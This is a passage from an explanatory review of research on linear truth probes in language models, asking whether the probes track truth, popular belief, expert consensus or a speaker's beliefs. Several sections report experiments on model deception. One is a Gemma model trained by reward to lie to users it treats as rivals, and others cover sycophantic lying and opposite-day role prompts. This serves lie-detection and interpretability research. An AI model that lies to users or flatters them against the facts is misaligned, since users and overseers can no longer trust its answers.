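| Larger than, smaller than | Spanish translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities, negated cities | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
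| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The most striking result is in the first row, where a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers distinguishes correct Spanish translations from wrong ones. Garg expresses such results as the share of the possible improvement over the wording baseline that the probe achieves, which here is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94 percent.

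The last two rows show how fragile this can be. Changing "larger than" to "smaller than" reverses the correct answer for every pair of numbers, so the wording-only classifier gets everything wrong, and the probe on the 13B model does almost as badly. The probe on the 70B model does better on this change but worse on negated cities. In both cases the training data contained only one of two opposite relations, so training didn't penalize the probe for picking up a property like association.

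These tests separate truth from topic and wording but not from human belief, since hardly anyone believes that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four or that the Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor".

### Changing the activations

A probe can also extract information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses his tips will make good forecasts, but the uncle does not believe those forecasts.

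Marks and Tegmark therefore tested whether their directions affect what a model does. They asked LLaMA-2 models to label Spanish translations as "TRUE" or "FALSE", and added θ to the activations of false statements or subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled θ so that, as measured by the probe, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is

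(D after adding θ − D before) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

A value of 0 means nothing changed, and a value of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

A difference-of-means direction learned from plain and negated statements about cities strongly changed how the 13B model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. The effect was 0.85 for false statements and 0.97 for true ones. With logistic regression, the effects were 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified about equally well.

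The result is less specific to truth than it seems, though. The difference-of-means direction from the text-probability dataset also had effects, of 0.70 and 0.54, in the same model, which Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain. They note that truth and probability correlate very strongly on the translations, so the test may not distinguish them. The experiment also cannot separate truth from belief, because if a model labels statements by what people generally accept, shifting its activations along a direction for common belief will also turn "FALSE" into "TRUE".

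### Model size and layers

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation of the failures on negation, attributing them more to the models than to the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored above 0.5, a low bar, on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Ravfogel and colleagues saw a similar progression while training their small networks, which memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line.

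*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* traces the failure to the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on plain city statements separates other plain statements almost perfectly, but its AUROC on negated statements is near 0, meaning that it usually ranks false ones above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe works on both kinds of statement. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore come from researchers looking at different depths in different models.

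Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on single statements carried over to statements joined by "and" and, less well, by "or". The probes also worked on questions outside the training topics, including trivia and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 55 percent of the trivia questions correctly. The probe accepted four fifths of its answers, and 64 percent of those were correct. Putting wrong answers among the worked examples in the MMLU prompt made almost no difference to the probe.

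Logical combinations separate truth from sentence form. The exam questions also help separate truth from public opinion, because most people don't know the answers and a probe that tracked public opinion should do poorly on them. But the people who write about these subjects usually do know the answers, so the probe could still be tracking expert consensus or common belief among those writers.

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain facts could also help distinguish faithful summaries of news articles from unfaithful ones. The direction may therefore partly track whether the surrounding text supports a sentence, which is different from whether the sentence is true.

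*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports weaker results on tasks where a model has to work something out, such as checking equations with up to three operations or statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country. On these tasks, a truth direction emerges only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts carry over poorly. These results are roughly what one would expect if the probes tracked common belief, since few people have an opinion on whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13. One would also expect them from a truth direction in a fairly small model that cannot reliably do the calculation without writing out the steps. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

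### Statements that are neither true nor false to the model

All the probes so far sort statements into true and false, but a model has no information either way about many statements. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 open models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Older kinds of probe, including difference of means, often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false, even when given a way to abstain.

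The paper's own method fits three probes, each of which separates one class of statement (true, false or neither) from the other two. It uses the activations at every token but looks for the signal in the last part of the statement, because a sentence like "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until "Latvia". It then combines the three probes into a probability for each class. The method worked better than the older probes and carried over better to other topics.

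Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. Exact opposites would lie on a single line and span one dimension, but these two effectively spanned 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. A low score on a "true" probe therefore does not by itself indicate falsehood.

This is a problem for anyone hoping to extract new medical facts from a model. A two-way probe may give a confident score to a claim about a drug the model has no information about. A three-way probe separates truth and falsehood from a lack of information, but it may partly be detecting strange made-up names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented examples need further validation. The three-way probe does not separate truth from belief, because nobody has an opinion about an invented name such as Staakess. They also warn that the labels come from human knowledge,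 so a probe may capture researchers' labelling choices instead of what the model represents.

### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model contains many truth directions, which would explain why some probes transfer well and others fail. Some directions work for all kinds of statement, some for a few, and others for only one. A probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of these directions, so poor transfer does not prove that the model lacks a general one.

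They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of the five transferred well to the other four. Testing across these five kinds separates truth from topic more thoroughly than testing across statements about cities and Spanish words.

It also gives a reason to doubt that such probes track only facts about the world. The fiction dataset counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and the ethics dataset counts behaviour as right if people generally recognise it as right. A direction for what people accept as correct would cover all five kinds. A direction for truth could also cover fiction, if the model takes the story as given, but it is less clear why it would cover ethics, unless general opinion on these simple cases is also correct.

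The probes largely failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To test the first, sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed to be an expert and preferred a particular answer. They counted an answer as a lie if the model had given a different one before. The probes hardly distinguished these answers from ones the model had not changed. This dataset sets the user's belief against the model's earlier answer, which may itself be wrong, rather than against the truth.

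In the second dataset, the model has to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as the lie. A probe that followed the literal facts would score close to 0 on these reversed labels, and one that followed the user's expectation would score close to 1. The results fit neither pattern. Finding out whether probes track the opinions of characters would take more direct tests.

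A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one. To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all kinds of statement, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They also removed directions that several kinds shared, then fitted new probes to one kind at a time. The general directions worked on every kind of statement, while the directions found by the final probes worked well on their own kind but performed close to chance on the others.

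They could also predict how well a probe would transfer. The measure compares two directions u and v by

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations of the test statements. It explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary angle between the directions. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, so it is not surprising that it predicts so well.

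Fine-tuning changes these relationships. Probes trained on facts reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the original versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chatbot versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots are more sycophantic than the models they come from. A truth direction found in a chatbot may therefore reflect fine-tuning as well as what the model learned from its corpus.

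The most general direction was also less useful for changing a model's answers than directions specific to one kind of statement. Ying and colleagues shifted Llama-8B's activations along these directions and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions increased the preference by an average of 0.05 in log probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The effects are small, but they suggest that a direction can separate true from false statements on every dataset without being the one the model uses to answer factual questions.

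## Statements that many people get wrong

Researchers can use popular misconceptions, but not facts that people agree on, to tell whether a probe detects truth or human belief. Of the statements on which truth and popular belief differ, misconceptions are also the easiest to collect, because experts have already corrected them and researchers can trust the labels.

### TruthfulQA and imitative falsehoods

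Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built the best-known collection, *TruthfulQA*. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories. A typical question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" They wrote questions that they expected some people to get wrong, tried them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used this experience to write another 380, which they did not test on GPT-3 first. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful but uninformative.

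Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might answer falsely. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, it gave 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. Better training should reduce such mistakes. An imitative falsehood, such as "stress" in the earlier ulcer example, is a false answer that is probable in the training text, so a model that learns the text better becomes more likely to give it.

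The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for instance, was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck.

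Imitation explains the larger models' worse performance better than the odd style of the questions does. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo/J also showed the same decline with size as GPT-3, although nobody had filtered the questions against it.

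The decline in TruthfulQA scores with model size did not last. In January 2025, Evans, Chua and Lin reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that the most capable models usually scored highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model, was probably close to human performance. Even models without fine-tuning improved with size, though they scored well below chatbots of similar general ability. Today's leading models are several generations newer. The questions and answers have been online since 2021, so a high score today may come partly from memorizing the test.

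### Probes that outdo the model's answers

A model that repeats a myth may still carry information that the myth is false. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues looked for such information in LLaMA-7B. They joined each TruthfulQA question to each of its true and false reference answers, which gave 5,918 pairs. They then fitted a separate linear probe to the last-token output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens.

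Probes on most heads did little better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3 percent of the held-out pairs correctly. LLaMA's answers were about 40 percentage points less accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the probe only has to judge an answer while the model has to compose one. Questions also average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers, so a probe that always answered "false" would be right about 56 percent of the time. Even so, the activations clearly contained information that LLaMA did not use in its answers.

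Li and colleagues then used the probes to change what the model wrote. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token, shifted their outputs along the direction from the average false answer to the average true one. They scored the results by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that refusing to answer would not earn a high score. For Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, the score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. In a comparison on the original LLaMA-7B, it rose from 30.5 to 42.3 percent, while shifting along a CCS direction gave 33.4 percent and a random direction gave 31.2. Scores improved in most question categories, with no clear pattern in which improved most.

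*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between activations and outputs in newer models. Probes on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 on TruthfulQA in 11 models. In the four models where the paper compared the two, output-based measures, such as the probability a model gives to an answer being true, reached only 0.44 to 0.64. The gap disappeared on ordinary questions. Qwen2-7B's own judgement of whether an answer was true reached 0.93 to 0.95 on science questions, common-sense questions and fact-checking claims, about as good as the probes. Cho and colleagues think the gap appears on TruthfulQA because the model asserts misconceptions confidently, so its outputs reflect what it believes and not whether it is correct.

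### Truth or myth-spotting

It is tempting to conclude that the model "knows" the truth and the probe has found it. But the labels allow another reading. In the earlier example with the coordinates t for truth and b for common belief, suppose that every TruthfulQA question has a popular wrong answer and an unpopular right one. The right answers then sit at (1, −1) and the wrong ones at (−1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction

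(2, −2),

which counts popularity against a statement as heavily as it counts truth in its favour. A probe with weights (0, −1), which ignores truth and rejects whatever most people believe, would get every question right. Misconceptions rule out a probe that simply follows common belief, but a probe trained on them may have learned to spot myths.

Testing the probe on ordinary facts, where b equals t, can separate the two. The score from the direction (2, −2) is then 2t − 2t = 0, so the probe should do no better than chance. Cho and colleagues found roughly that. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC between 0.39 and 0.66 on the science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, depending on the model.

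Steering worked slightly better for Li and colleagues. Shifting LLaMA-7B's activations along the directions from TruthfulQA raised its accuracy on MMLU from 35.7 to 40.2 percent, on Natural Questions (real Google queries) from 46.6 to 51.3, and on TriviaQA from 89.6 to 91.1. But for the last two, they had asked GPT-4 to write the most plausible-sounding false answer to each question. A direction that made the model less likely to choose plausible but false answers would raise those two scores even if it did not track truth in general.

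Poor transfer might also come from the wording of the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory score 79.6 percent on TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the wording in this version still gives clues. A classifier trained on six features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations, picked out true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy without seeing any questions. Negation mattered most, since the right reply to a question about a myth is often "No". According to the paper's project page, 25 percent of true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of false ones.

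To see whether probes pick up these clues, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new questions about misconceptions. The false answers were longer, hedged and negative, and the true answers were plain assertions. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of nine small models, using either all of TruthfulQA or a cleaned version without the 314 pairs with the strongest clues. They then tested the classifiers on the new questions and on neutral factual questions with naturally worded answers. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the classifier preferred the true answer, for five of the nine models.

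| Model | Reversed clues, trained on all | Reversed clues, trained on cleaned | Neutral facts, trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7 | 45.0 | 63.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8 | 73.3 | 53.4 |

Guessing would get 50 percent, so the Llama classifier mostly relied on the clues. Cleaning the training data significantly improved results for five of the nine models, but the results remained modest, and the neutral facts were hard for every classifier. Each of these classifiers used one fixed vector per text, whereas Li and colleagues could choose the best of many attention heads, so a better probe might rely less on such clues. Cho and colleagues ruled out answer length as the main explanation for their probes' results, but they say they did not address negation.

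The obvious remedy is to train on misconceptions and ordinary facts together. In the two-coordinate example, ordinary facts contribute (2, 2) and misconceptions (2, −2), and their sum, (4, 0), depends only on truth. Cho and colleagues tried something similar by training probes on several datasets and testing them on one they had left out. Training on several datasets raised the average AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five fine-tuned models. However, these averages come from tests on the science, common-sense and fact-checking questions, and the training data included other questions of the same kind. Those questions could explain the improvement, so it does not show that the probes had stopped responding to popularity.

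### Myths and measured popularity

Lin and colleagues expected some people to get each question wrong, but did not measure what proportion did. Few later studies have measured this proportion and compared it with what happens inside a model. Most relevant work examines only the models' answers.

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked four chatbots about 50 popular claims from a book of psychological myths, including that stress is the primary cause of ulcers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted 8 percent of the claims, Llama 3.3 accepted 22 percent, and GPT-4o accepted 24 percent. Psychology students in an earlier survey accepted 51 to 63 percent, so the chatbots don't simply reproduce common belief. But the correct answer was "false" for all 50 claims, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect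 score.

Koopman and Zuccon also had a language model write a passage for or against each myth and gave the passage to the chatbots as background. With the supporting passages, Llama 3.3 accepted 65 percent of the myths. With the refutations, three of the four chatbots accepted none and GPT-4o accepted 8 percent. Models thus store both the myth and the case against it, so a probe could find either.

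*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested 15 true claims as well as 15 widely believed falsehoods (one about goldfish memory) and 15 open questions. Eight small models revised their confidence in each claim after receiving another opinion. Qwen2.5-0.5B's average confidence rose by 0.23 on true claims and 0.25 on false ones, so the model seems to have been agreeing with anything. Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence rose by 0.19 on true claims and fell by 0.09 on false ones. Its answers evidently didn't depend only on how widely believed a claim was, unless the true claims happened to be much more widely believed than the false ones.

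Two other studies measured human belief. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) compares models' answers with people's survey answers on a large set of statements. The study asked each model whether it agreed with a statement and whether most people would. The two answers differed about 10 percent of the time, so models can distinguish their own verdict from public opinion, at least in what they write. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) gives belief scores for individual misconceptions about psychology. The average score was 85 for the claim that people learn best in their preferred learning style and 63 for the claim that body language easily gives liars away.

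With scores like these, researchers could run a test that is mostly missing so far. They would collect true and false statements, some widely believed and some not, with similar wording in each group, then train a probe only on ordinary facts and test it on the misconceptions. In the two-coordinate example, a probe can pass on both ordinary facts and misconceptions only if its weight on truth is larger than the absolute value of its weight on belief. With graded survey scores, a regression could estimate both weights. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* does part of this for the beliefs of past eras, which it finds nearly perpendicular to its truth direction.

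Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that earlier studies found in models as consistency with the majority of training examples. That majority may not match what most people believe. Many web pages about goldfish memory exist only to debunk the myth that it is short, so a model could reject the myth just because most of its training examples do. Researchers would have to measure how often each claim is asserted in the training corpus as well as how many people believe it. A model may also be mistaken. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tests truth probes on models' own wrong answers and suggests that the probes track what the model believes. A probe that labels a myth true might therefore reflect the model's error rather than public opinion.

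### Errors that nobody needs to write down

People rarely write down some of their mistaken beliefs. Reno is northwest of San Diego, but most people asked to point from San Diego to Reno point northeast, because California is mostly west of Nevada. Few writers state that San Diego is west of Reno, so few correct the mistake, and a model cannot easily get the answer right by reproducing a correction from its training text.

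Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*, asked three models for the direction between 14 pairs of cities, ten times per pair. For seven pairs, the positions of the cities' states, countries or continents suggest the wrong direction. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Pairs of cities | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-70B |
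|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading (7 pairs) | 15.7 | 32.9 | 7.1 |
| Not misleading (7) | 85.7 | 85.7 | 88.6 |
| Same state (2) | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Different states (4) | 45 | 80 | 37.5 |
| Different countries (4) | 32.5 | 52.5 | 45 |
| Different continents (4) | 50 | 25 | 50 |

These models repeated the human errors, though not equally. On the three misleading pairs within the United States, including San Diego and Reno, GPT-4 was right 22 times out of 30, compared with 8 for GPT-3.5 and 5 for Llama-2. But all three always got the direction between Rome and Philadelphia wrong. Rome is slightly further north, although people tend to picture southern Europe as south of the northern United States.

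The errors could have come from people's writing, or the models could have inferred a city's position from its state, as people do. The directions themselves could also have been harder to judge. Toronto is only 4 degrees south of due east from Portland, and models generally did worse when a direction was this close to a compass point. In nearly all the misleading pairs, most of the wrong answers still got the nearest compass point right.

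GPT-4 sometimes printed the correct coordinates of Portland and Toronto and then gave the wrong direction. It therefore had the facts but did not use them in its answer, much like LLaMA-7B with misconceptions. All three models are old, and newer ones that reason step by step should be able to compare two coordinates easily. Researchers can recover map coordinates from a model's activations, so a more interesting test would be to check whether the recovered longitudes put Reno west of San Diego, where it is, or east, where people imagine it.

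### When the experts are wrong

Even a perfect score on tests of popular myths would not show that a model tracks the facts, because debunked myths have been refuted in print. Lin and colleagues wrote that their standard for truth resembles that of scientific articles or Wikipedia, and they give a source for the right answer to each question. A model that had learned which writers are reliable could do very well by repeating what they wrote.

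We can add a coordinate e to the earlier example, with +1 for statements that experts accept and −1 for those they reject. On a debunked myth, e equals t and b equals −t, so the score is

w_t·t + w_e·e + w_b·b = (w_t + w_e − w_b)·t.

Truth and expert consensus agree on these myths, so only the sum of their weights matters, just as only the sum of the weights on truth and common belief matters on agreed facts. Testing more myths therefore cannot separate truth from expert consensus. Separating them requires claims that experts accepted and that later turned out to be false, with no one having published the error before the model's training text ended.

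Retracted papers are one source of such claims. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took 141 claims from 91 papers that journals retracted after 2024 and that are in a public training corpus, and turned them into two sets of questions. OLMo-3-7B, a model from the family trained on that corpus, gave exactly the expected answer to 88 percent of one set and 85 percent of the other. Llama-3-8B scored 85 and 76 percent. However, Paul and colleagues used OLMo's own answers to decide which questions to keep, which inflates OLMo's score and may also make the questions easier for other models.

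The study was designed to test methods for making models forget, so it shows only that models reproduce retracted claims. They may not represent those claims as true, just as a student can correctly answer a question about a paper without believing it. Probing the activations would be more informative, ideally with a comparison group of similar papers that have not been retracted. Retraction is also an imperfect label for false claims, since journals sometimes retract papers for plagiarism or missing ethical approval, and the claims in those papers may be true.

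Studies that failed to replicate are a better source, because someone has repeated the experiment. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson et al., 2025) used 14 studies, five of which had failed to replicate. Models played the participants, and the researchers checked whether the original effect appeared in the simulated answers. Mistral 7B reached an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 77 percent. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B reached 67 percent, and Qwen 2 7B reached 55 percent.

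These scores are hard to interpret because they cover only 14 studies. Always predicting success would score 78 percent if F1 is calculated for successful replications, and always predicting failure would score 53 percent if it is calculated for failures. The replications were also complete before the experiment, so the models' training data may have included reports of them.

A stricter test would use findings that specialists accepted at a model's known training cutoff and that were later retested. Researchers would compare the findings that replicated with those that failed, matching the two groups by field, age and number of citations. A probe that tracks expert consensus should score both groups alike. If it scored the failed findings lower, it would be tracking something beyond the consensus, though perhaps only small samples and surprising results, which a careful reader could also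 have noticed.

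## Whether probes follow the beliefs of characters and past eras

Large groups of people share popular misconceptions and expert errors, but a language model also has to predict individual writers and characters, who make mistakes of their own. Researchers can test whether a probe follows the speaker's beliefs by changing the speaker but not the facts. Historical figures are especially useful for this test because many of their mistakes were the expert consensus of their day.

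### Opinions voiced in the prompt

The loss used in contrast-consistent search (CCS) does not favour truth over common belief. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss is compatible with any way of sorting yes-no questions into two groups.

Suppose the questions are split into two groups. A probe could score the "Yes" version of each question 1 and the "No" version 0 in one group, and do the reverse in the other. Each question's two scores then add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both parts of the loss are zero. The questions could be split by their correct answers, by the answers a particular character would give, or by coin toss.

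A second theorem, which covers imperfect probes, shows that reversing any CCS probe's answers on any set of questions leaves its loss unchanged. Suppose a probe gives the two versions of a question 0.9 and 0.2, which counts as a yes. Subtracting each score from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which counts as a no. The consistency loss is 0.01 either way. The confidence loss also stays the same in the corrected form that Farquhar and colleagues use, which rewards scores near 1 as much as scores near 0.

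The theorems do not show that training would find such probes, or that they could be linear. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with film reviews and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. With an ordinary prompt, CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, sorted the prompts by their last word with 100 percent accuracy.

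The next experiment replaced the random words with an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and said at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the reviews' actual sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla, but it took several in a model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

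Farquhar and colleagues warn that they do not know whether these probes found a representation of Alice's belief. Every prompt used "positive" or "negative" once for Alice's view and once for the candidate answer, so a probe that only detected whether the two words matched would predict her opinion perfectly.

A third experiment avoided this by leaving Alice's opinion unstated. In the worked examples, she sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she refused to say "company" because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right topic, and an instruction-tuned model hardly showed the effect.

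Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answer, and the search without labels had found something more prominent instead. Farquhar and colleagues also disagree with Burns's hope that a model has only a few truth-like features to sort through. Text on the internet comes from many political groups, cultures and believers in various superstitions, and representing what each of them believes would help a model predict that text.

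Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, found that Mistral-7B-Instruct represents the beliefs of characters in short stories. They fitted linear probes to single attention heads in the model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk without her seeing. Many heads carried information about what was really in the pitcher. A smaller group in the middle layers also carried information about what the character believed, and probes on these heads reached over 80 percent accuracy.

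Zhu and colleagues then shifted the activations towards "true for the character, false in fact". Accuracy on questions about characters' mistaken beliefs rose from 33 to 66 percent, while shifting them in a random direction had no effect. So, at least in a story, a model can represent what is true separately from what somebody believes. But the narrator supplies the facts in these stories, so the experiment does not test anything the model learned about the real world.

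### Models trained to make mistakes for one character

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained mistaken characters into the models themselves. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of twelve kinds of question, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each one learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 47 + 38 = 95 and rejects the correct answer, 85.

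Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the correct answer even though the model gave Bob's. In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as it did at its best layer.

They measured success as

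(AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well a probe trained on Bob's answers identifies the truth, and the ceiling is how well a probe trained on the correct answers does on Alice's questions. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between the two. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

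In the harder test, CCS recovered 54 percent when it learned from Alice's easy questions alone, but only 15 percent when it learned from all the questions, including Bob's. This drop is expected from the experiments with Alice's film reviews, because Bob's questions add another consistent pattern for the search to find.

These results are evidence against the idea that every truth probe follows the speaker's beliefs. However, Bob is an artificial character, created by fairly light fine-tuning that attached a single rule to his name in a model that otherwise answered correctly. A real writer's mistakes are connected to many other beliefs, and the model was trained on a great deal of text containing such mistakes.

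The probes could also have turned out differently, because on Alice's questions the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so the labels don't distinguish between the two. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this "perfect aliasing" and shows how misleading it can be. In his prompts, a secret value of 0 or 1 is stated and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. He used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, and it ended up lying to rivals every time.

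Jayabahu fitted one probe only on conversations with allies. At the last layer, its AUROC on conversations with rivals was 0.006, so it almost always ranked the secret values the wrong way round. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the truth when the model lied. The ally-only probe had learned a direction that, in the last layer, followed the answer the model was supposed to give.

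The second probe had about twice as many examples to learn from, which may explain part of the improvement. It may also have detected a stored copy of the value from the prompt, since the task required no inference. Still, the experiment shows that a truth probe's failure on a lying character is weak evidence that the truth is missing from the activations. The results also match Mallen and colleagues' finding about depth, because in the models where the ally-only probe failed at the last layer, it had usually worked perfectly at earlier layers.

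### Earlier sentences and long conversations

A passage can affect a probe's score without containing a named character. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how much a probe's score for one statement depends on the statements before it. For example, a prompt might contain the question of when New York has its shortest period of daylight, then the statement that December is winter there, then the answer "June". A probe should score "June" lower with that statement than without it.

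The probes responded to preceding statements as expected. A difference-of-means probe on Llama-2-7B, fitted on examples without preceding statements, gave conclusions an average score of about 0.5 when they appeared alone. The average rose to 0.71 after statements that supported the conclusion and fell to 0.31 after statements that contradicted it. But irrelevant text also moved the scores. Strings of random characters had about 0.68 times the effect of relevant statements, and unrelated sentences about 0.79 times. For logistic regression probes, the two figures were 1.04 and 0.90, so irrelevant text moved the scores about as much as relevant statements did. Fitting the probes on examples with preceding statements reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

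Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of the earlier statements along the same direction, away from "true". Scores for the conclusions that those statements supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, which suggests that the model uses this direction when it draws an inference. A chatbot version of OLMo was affected more than the original by whether the prompt had called the earlier statement correct or incorrect. Fine-tuning may have made it more likely to accept earlier assertions as true. If so, a probe on a chatbot may partly measure whether a claim fits earlier statements in the conversation.

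A whole conversation can have a much larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe to the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google chatbot, on correct and incorrect answers to simple questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The first version of the probe reversed when the prompt announced that it was "opposite day" and gave examples of backwards answers. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, so that it would not just follow the answer the model was expected to give.

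This improved direction still reversed during longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues fed Gemma existing conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model talks about whether it is conscious. In another, a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored incorrect answers to questions about the topic above correct ones, while general facts kept roughly their original scores. Gemma's own accuracy also fell, from 78 percent to zero on the questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general facts.

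Other experiments suggest that the role a model plays affects the scores more than the topic does. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. The scores changed much less when the model wrote a science-fiction story about a conscious language model. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and do not think its underlying knowledge had changed.

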